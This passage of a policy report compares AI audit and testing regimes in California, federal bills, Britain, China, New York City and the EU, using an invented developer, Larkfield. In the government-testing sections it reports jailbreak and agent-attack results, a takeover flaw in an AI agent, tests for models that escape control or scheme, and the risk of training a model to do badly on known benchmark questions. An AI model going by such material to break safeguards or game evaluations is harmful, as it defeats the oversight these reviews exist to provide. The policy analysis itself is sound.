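Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called it a landmark law that put California in the lead on assessing AI's safety risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). However, SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo a covered AI audit to develop, release or operate an AI system. AB 1405 requires auditors to register but does not require developers to use them. A duty to be audited would have to come from another law, and SB 53 does not contain one.

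The two laws may still increase the use of auditors. Larkfield could promise in its SB 53 framework to use a designated IVO, and would then have to keep that promise. A customer or insurer could require a developer to use one. California could also require audits later, when auditors may be better prepared to do them. For now, a developer that expects to fail an audit can choose not to have one.

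Virginia has moved even more slowly and is only studying, under HB 797 and SB 384, whether to license IVOs. The study could help other states decide how to license them, but it does not require any developer to hire one.

### Is it too early to license anyone?

Trade groups objected in Illinois that standards are immature, and that objection is stronger against the IVO's adequacy assessment than against a compliance audit. As the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains, assessors often struggle to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to and to predict how people will use a system. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most.

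King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the bill handles this uncertainty well because it licenses organisations to make judgements instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. IVOs could change their methods as models changed, without waiting for Congress. Fathom also supports the bill and expects it to create a competitive market of verifiers, but Fathom has campaigned for this approach and so has an interest in its success.

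Flexibility would help once good methods exist, but they still have to be developed. Before granting a licence, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant's plan was adequate to ensure acceptable safeguards. With today's methods, an honest official might refuse every applicant, and the assessments would never start. A less demanding official might license several IVOs with quite different methods, and developers could choose the easiest. The minimum requirements for assessments would therefore matter a great deal, but the bill gives the under secretary only 180 days to write them.

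An assessor also needs good records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late unless companies keep records as events happen. The bill would make developers and IVOs keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but it does not expressly require developers to log safety tests as they run them. Congress could usefully add a duty like the one New York dropped, which would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be replicated.

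### Are there enough auditors?

The auditor shortage that trade groups warned about in Illinois would matter more under the federal bill, because an IVO must understand dangerous models well enough to judge a developer's safeguards. It must also be independent of the AI industry, where many of the people with that knowledge have worked.

But the bill would not need many IVOs, because probably no more than about ten companies exceed both higher thresholds. An IVO could also subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the result. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs had licences, how much work they could take on and how independent they were.

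The starting rule is a weakness because licensing a single IVO would start the one-year deadline for every very large developer, however few clients that IVO could take. If six companies needed an assessment and the IVO could take two, the other four would break the law through no fault of their own, unless more IVOs were licensed within the year. The EU's code of practice exempts companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator, but the FRONTIER Act does not. A temporary exemption would solve this, provided developers had to prove they had made a real effort to hire an IVO.

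California does not require anyone to buy an audit, so a shortage of auditors would not put developers in breach of the law. The registration rule could slightly reduce the supply from 2029, but competent firms should have little trouble meeting its light requirements. Lack of business is a bigger threat to the new profession there, since firms have little reason to train auditors while audits are optional.

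### Would state rules fragment?

Developers may have to satisfy several sets of requirements if each state writes its own audit law. If New York passes A. 11636, which would add a yearly audit to the RAISE Act, then by 2029 Larkfield could need a competent auditor in Illinois, a state-accredited verifier in New York and a registered auditor for any covered audit in California. The reports could differ in scope, and the states might set different requirements for auditor independence.

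So far this is mostly a prediction, because only Illinois has required yearly audits. The states have also copied much of one another's wording, and one firm could probably qualify in all three. SB 813 directs California's agency to follow existing standards where practical and to let companies reuse reports prepared under similar rules.

A single federal law would reduce duplication, and states could still help enforce the FRONTIER Act. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive assessment reports and sue developers for penalties, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause theirs. But states could no longer require stricter audits if the federal ones proved weak.

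The bill's wording also leaves unclear whether existing state laws would survive. The bill stops states from enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas it covers. The word "enforce" suggests that the bill would block Illinois's audit requirement, but Illinois could argue that the requirement is not "new." California's two laws would probably survive because they place duties on auditors rather than developers.

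If the bill did override the existing state laws, it would do so as soon as it became law. The federal duties to publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor would begin a year later, so for that year a developer might have neither duty under any American law. Congress could close the gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

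## Government bodies as testers: the United States, Britain and China

The FRONTIER Act would have private firms assess the largest developers and a federal official license the firms. The American and British governments already test models themselves, but only when the developer agrees. China requires developers to pass a government review before they offer a chatbot to the public, but the review mainly covers prohibited content and barely addresses the dangers that most concern American and British testers.

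### The American testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The previous name is still more familiar.

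CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated the earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

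The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its public release. Developers often provide a version with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow work in classified settings.

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that, as part of this work, CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over the agent's computer in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

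CAISI could not have ordered that repair, but OpenAI had good commercial reasons to make it. NIST describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements" and mentions no penalty in its announcement for a company that withholds a model or ignores a warning. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also doubts CAISI's independence, because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The ChatGPT Agent case suggests that an agency in that role can still test rigorously. But if it needs a company's goodwill to see future models, it has a reason not to publicize its criticism of earlier ones.

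### The June 2026 executive order

After Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, the Trump administration considered a more formal system. The president planned to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The postponement reportedly followed calls from technology executives and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

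The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Several departments must develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

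Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, is training a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Under the order, it could go through these steps:

1. Larkfield asks the government whether the model is a covered one.
2. If it is, Larkfield gives officials access for up to 30 days, with protections for its trade secrets.
3. Larkfield and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, which might include a bank or a power company that needs to repair its own systems.
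4. Larkfield releases the model more widely when it chooses.

Larkfield could refuse to take part at any stage. Even if officials found something alarming, the order would not empower them to stop the release. Congress could still pass a law requiring a licence.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen might not qualify as a covered model. CAISI could still test it under its own agreement with the developer.

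The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described its contents based on accounts from people briefed at the White House. The framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It restricts access to a model during the review and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

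The White House reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will receive, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is strange from a safety point of view, because the developer of a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model after a problem appears, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy, since a 30-day review could discourage American companies from publishing open models.

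Secrecy also affects competition. Axios reported that companies not invited to the August meetings did not know the rules, and it was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics warned Washington might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start". Officials have a good reason to classify the benchmark questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing partners.

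### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a further agreement with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they worked, and set up board committees to consider the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text describes the steps as voluntary.

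Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework. The accord relies on auditors rather than government testers, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time, which could help legislators who want an audit requirement like Illinois's.

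### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme to release an advanced model. The Department of Energy, which oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories, would run the programme.

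The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. The department would have to set up the programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed a covered system without meeting these duties would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, while California's maximum is $1 million for an entire violation.

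The department's tests would look for signs that a system could escape human control, scheme against its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or help a foreign adversary build weapons. Some tests would be classified, and some would try to defeat the safeguards using techniques at least as strong as those expected from real attackers. The developer would receive a formal report.

The bill does not set a pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully would apparently meet the condition for release even if its model received a terrible report. At first, the programme would compel developers to reveal what their models can do, and Congress would decide later what to forbid. The energy secretary would use the test results to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight and send it to Congress within 360 days.

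Congress has not passed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Steptoe, a law firm, listed only one enacted law in the 3 August update of its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026): the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill faces the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

| American arrangement | Must developers take part? | Could the government use it to stop a release? |
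|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | No | No |
| June 2026 executive order | No | No |
| September 2026 accord | No | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (not law) | Yes | Only if the developer refused to take part |

Steptoe also lists a more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a law requiring the federal government to approve AI products before release. That requirement would be true preclearance, but the later law would have to create the approval system.

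### Britain: a larger institute without legal powers

Britain created its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, originally under the name AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and by December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. No statute lets it demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer. It relies on agreements with companies and on the promises they made at international AI summits.

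A company can therefore decide when AISI sees its model. Time reported in August 2025 that Google had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it that March. Testing after release can still improve safeguards, but customers already have access to the model by then.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that legislation would put AISI on a statutory footing. The government introduced no such bill in the parliamentary session that ran into 2026, and none appears to be before Parliament now. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed his own bill in that session, but it would have created a separate AI authority instead of giving AISI powers.

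AISI has published more about its attacks on safeguards than CAISI has. Its results show that attackers still succeed, though sometimes only after much more work.

| Date | What AISI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several leading models, unnamed | All were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks |
| March–April 2025 | 22 models working as agents, in a public contest run with the security company Gray Swan | About 1.8 million attempted attacks, of which more than 60,000 succeeded |
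| December 2025 | Every system whose safeguards AISI had tested | A universal jailbreak in each one |

About one in 30 attacks succeeded in the 2025 contest. The contest rewarded large numbers of attempts, so its success rate does not show how long a skilled attacker would need to succeed.

The December 2025 report measured that effort directly. For biological misuse, the effort rose fortyfold, from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another. The increase shows that a developer can make safeguards much stronger within half a year, but the comparison covers only two models in one field. AISI found that protection varied widely between models and between kinds of harmful request.

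Seven hours of expert work would deter many casual users but would be a small obstacle to a well-organised group. Once an expert had found a working attack, other people could copy it in minutes until the developer blocked it.

AISI did not name the two models. Withholding the names protects its relationship with the companies, and naming the weaker model could have attracted attackers. But a customer or legislator who read the report could not tell which developer had released the model whose safeguards took ten minutes to break.

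### China: an assessment before public release

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can keep a chatbot off the market. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company uses only for its own research or work. A provider must complete a security assessment and make a filing if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

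The process has four main steps:

1. The provider assesses its service or commissions a third party to do it. The yardstick is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators expect providers to meet it.
2. The provider sends its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, together with documents such as its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
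3. Provincial officials examine the file and test the service themselves. They then pass the case to the CAC in Beijing, which can carry out further checks.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, the service goes on a public list and can launch. A company that builds on another provider's filed model can usually use a simpler registration procedure.

The standard sets minimum sample sizes and pass rates:

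| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
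| Questions the model should not refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last requirement stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. This bank includes questions about China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. The model has to answer them, and its answers have to be acceptable.

The standard fixes the size of the question banks and the subjects they must cover, but the provider writes the questions. Larkfield could fill its bank with easy questions, and it would pass the general test even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers were unacceptable. The regulator's own tests matter because Larkfield does not control them, but they also make the outcome harder to predict. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear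 reasons and passing took months of guessing and adjusting.

The general question bank must cover 31 risks in five groups. One group concerns "core socialist values" and includes inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting separatism, and spreading extremism, violence or obscenity. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. Some of these rules offer user protections that would be familiar elsewhere, but the strictest coverage requirements apply to the "core socialist values" and discrimination groups.

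The standard sets no pass rate for how well a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a network without human help, deceive its developer or escape control. A model could fail for promoting terrorism, but not for being highly skilled at hacking. Chinese officials know about these dangers. In September 2025, the committee responsible for the standard helped publish a voluntary governance framework that discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but companies do not have to pass a test for these dangers before launching a chatbot.

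A pass rate is also a poor measure of security against attack, because it shows how often a model gives a bad answer across a sample of questions, while an attacker looks for one question that works. AISI's search for universal jailbreaks addresses that problem more directly.

By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed China's filing process, which shows that a state can review hundreds of services before release. But such reviews are much easier when testers mostly need to read answers to short questions. Evaluating hacking ability can require simulated networks and weeks of specialist work, and nobody has shown that a government could do that for hundreds of models a year.

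### Why use government testers?

A state tester's clearest advantage is classified knowledge. To judge whether a model gives useful advice on nuclear weapons, a tester has to know which answers are correct, and much of that information is secret. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration from 2024 for this reason. The National Security Agency may know which software flaws hostile governments are already exploiting. Few private evaluators could have this knowledge, and a government would be reckless to give it to all of them.

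Government testers also don't need a fee from the developer, but CAISI and AISI still need its permission to see an unreleased model. A tester that can't legally compel access can be financially independent and still have to keep developers happy. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can compel access.

The American centre is too small for its task. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have provided $100 million a year, though partly to build and oversee a system of private auditors.

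More money would not solve the staffing problem quickly. Hatheway writes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, where they earn more than universities can pay. Governments face the same competition. Hatheway would rather fund a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and a remit covering subjects beyond national security, such as privacy. Such a network would protect testing from company and government pressure, but the institutes would still need access to models and, for some tests, to classified information.

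### Political pressure and delay

Recent events at CAISI show how vulnerable a government tester can be to disruption. In April 2026, its new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former government officials told ABC News that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

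Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders could hardly detect this while the centre publishes nothing. The US road safety agency, by contrast, publishes its crash test results.

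Governments may also want to use the capability they are testing. A model that finds unknown software flaws is a danger to the public but also a useful tool for an intelligence agency. The NSA may be the most competent American body to measure that skill, but it is an awkward choice to decide how widely the model should be available to others. The risk in China is different, because the regulator can block chatbots and uses that power to enforce political limits on what they say.

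Delay is a more ordinary problem. The 30 days in the June order are close to the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests for outside evaluators, so the period is not unusually long for serious testing. It could still put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals skip the voluntary review. Waiting can also harm security, since the order lets the government test a model before trusted partners receive it. A hospital or bank might spend those weeks with flaws that the model could have helped it find.

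Testing itself can go wrong too, as it did in July 2026 when an AISI test affected people outside it.

Legislation could remove some of these weaknesses by giving a testing body guaranteed access, a protected budget, a director with a fixed term, a deadline for each test and a duty to publish results with only narrow redactions. Of these, the June order provides only a 30-day limit. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would guarantee access, but the programme would still answer to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time.

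## Two audit mandates already in force: New York City hiring tools and large EU platforms

Illinois's audits of frontier developers begin in 2028, so they have no results yet, but two older laws already have a record. New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Neither law concerns frontier models, but both show how companies, auditors and officials behave when audits are mandatory.

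### The impact ratio

New York City's law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. Such a tool might rank CVs or score recorded interviews. An employer may use it only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

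New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the required calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool put forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.

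Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool puts forward 100 of the men and 45 of the women.

- Selection rate for men: 100 ÷ 200 = 0.50
- Selection rate for women: 45 ÷ 100 = 0.45
- Impact ratio for women: 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor also repeats the calculation for combinations of race and sex.

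US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scored 0.5 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though the employer might still face a lawsuit under federal discrimination law. The required audit also doesn't cover age or disability.

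### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) measured how many employers had published an audit. The researchers picked 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched these employers' websites and job listings as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

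They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the employers had no job openings in New York City at the time. Of the 267 that had openings there, 14 (about 5 per cent) had published an audit.

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law, because DCWP's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's judgement. The employer decides whether its own hiring process fits this description. Two companies could use identical software, and only one of them would need an audit. The researchers arranged for Consumer Reports to email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

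Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or never had to obey it. The search also took place within five months of the law taking effect, so some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

Other employers may have had an audit and not published it. In a companion study, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold results, because a low impact ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits they found were below 0.8. So few low ratios would be expected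 if employers were hiding bad results, although the study could not prove that they were.

### What the published audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, from only 31 organisations. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city appeared to have no public register of audits. Some employers had posted a new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024.

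In this larger collection, 53 per cent of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An audit reports many ratios, so a large share of audits can contain a low ratio even if only a small share of all ratios are low.

The reported ratios were also less certain than they looked, because in 83 per cent of the audits the auditor left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown. In the example above, suppose another 30 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 30 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 45 ÷ 130, or about 0.35, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.69. If all 30 were women whom the tool selected, the ratio would rise to 1.15.

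Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Even that is too high for an employer to claim that its audit has ruled out bias.

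Some audits included no real applicants. The city lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. In some cases, auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results cannot show how a tool treats real people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

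The rules allowed much of this. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything.

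### An agency that waited for complaints

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP mostly waited for complaints, but people who tried to complain had trouble reaching it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

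The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations when they reviewed the same 32 companies in which DCWP had found one problem. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods used, and how employers posted the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

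DCWP took the 32 company names from research by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified companies with published audits. It therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply, not the much larger group that had published nothing. The department had a formal procedure for reviewing audits and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it largely used neither.

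DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. It refused to investigate why so few people complained, or to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. This was a mistake, because applicants who never learn that software rejected them won't know to complain, so a shortage of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

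Enforcement may become stricter. Since early 2026, DCWP has had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York City's problem of scope because the European Commission designates each "very large" platform and search engine by name. These services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first 19 included Facebook, TikTok, X, Wikipedia and five Google services.

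Article 37 of the Act requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service poses to society and letting users turn off recommendations based on profiling. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance". In financial auditing, this means high but not absolute confidence.

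The company chooses its auditor, within limits that appear in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a copy of this part of the Act:

- **Other services.** The auditor must not have sold the company non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- **Length of engagement.** The auditor may not have audited the company under Article 37 for more than ten consecutive years.
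- **Fees.** The auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

Illinois has only one of these limits, the one on fees. The EU's rules still let an auditor earn money from the company for unrelated work, such as tax advice. They also set no minimum term, so a company can change auditors after one year.

Large accounting and consulting firms have done much of the auditing. EY audited Facebook and Instagram in the first round, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also lists EY's audits of Google's services and Pinterest.

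The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For any opinion other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific changes and a timetable for making them, according to the clause reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The company then has a month to say in writing what it will do or why it rejects the recommendations. It may redact confidential material from the published audit but must send the complete version to the Commission, whereas Illinois officials have no right to see unredacted audits.

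### Mostly negative opinions, mostly positive findings

The first audit reports came out in late 2024 and ranged from 109 to 350 pages, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes*. Wikipedia's was the only one without a negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, a year later, auditors gave 19 platforms a negative overall opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments. Only Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, received a fully positive opinion. The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published an audit.

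These overall opinions sound worse than the detailed findings, because failing a single duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2026) compares the auditors' conclusions across the two rounds:

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Some of the negative conclusions were also for partial failures. The 2025 audit of the Play app store (Google, 2025) separates duties that Google had not met from those it had partly met, and marks the partial failures that Google had already corrected.

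KPMG describes the change between the rounds as steady improvement. The platforms may well have fixed problems that the first auditors found, but more lenient auditing could also explain the figures. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in the more flattering explanation.

The percentages are also hard to compare between companies, because the platforms helped decide what counted as compliance. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that the reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. Deloitte found that platforms had interpreted the Act's terms differently. An auditor could therefore give two companies the same positive conclusion for meeting different standards.

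DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors assessed eight platforms popular with influencers against the rule that platforms must let users declare when a post is advertising. The auditors concluded that all eight complied, even though the auditors disagreed about what the rule required and some tested compliance more rigorously than others. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied all 19 first-round audits and found that auditors had serious difficulty verifying platforms' transparency practices.

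Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* took a more favourable view, calling the risk assessments and audits the most comprehensive and independent analysis of these platforms so far. The Commission and national regulators have also used the reports to identify the most common risks across the EU, as Scott (2025) describes in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*.

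### X changes its auditor

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets detailed rules for these audits, describes independent audits as an important tool for supervising platforms. The case of X raises doubts about how much the Commission relies on them.

FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, was more critical than the auditors of other platforms. It reached unfavourable conclusions even about duties the Commission was then investigating. Other auditors seem to have been more cautious about such duties, since KPMG notes that Commission investigations still constrain audits' overall conclusions. X then replaced FTI with BDO. Albert (2025) argues in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X did this instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations, and asks how seriously the Commission takes the audits.

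Article 37 allowed X to change auditors. The ten-year limit stops an auditor from staying too long, but a critical auditor is more likely to leave too early. Requiring a company to keep its auditor for several years, or to justify a dismissal to the Commission, would give critical auditors some protection.

### What carries over to frontier AI

New York City's problem of scope is the least likely to recur. A huge number of employers in the city each decide whether the law covers them, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, and everyone in the field knows who they are. The American laws set their thresholds by computing power and revenue, not by how a company describes its own decisions. If Larkfield, the invented developer, were well above both thresholds and published no audit in Illinois, the attorney general would know whom to ask. A company close to a threshold could still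 dispute its status, since outsiders often don't know how much computing power went into a model.

Developers have some discretion over which models to test. Larkfield might call a new model a minor update and skip the tests its framework requires for new models, or use the EU code's exemption for models no riskier than an earlier one. An auditor therefore has to examine decisions not to test as well as the tests. Developers could help by keeping a list of every model they exempted, with the reasons.

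Published criteria are just as necessary for frontier AI. New York City published an exact formula, but auditors could satisfy it with random numbers because the city's rules for the data were not strict enough. The EU let platforms define many of their own benchmarks, and Illinois will let developers do much the same through their frameworks. Similarly, a developer could test a model with too little computing power. The logs would be complete and the low score accurate, but the test would reveal little about how dangerous the model is.

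Good criteria would therefore cover the conditions of a test as well as the score. They could specify which version of the model the developer must test, how much computing power the model gets and how many attempts it has. They could also require auditors to report how much any missing evidence might change the result, as Gerchick and colleagues did. If Larkfield had kept logs for only eight of its ten simulated attacks, and six of those eight had succeeded, the auditor could report that between six and eight of the ten attacks succeeded.

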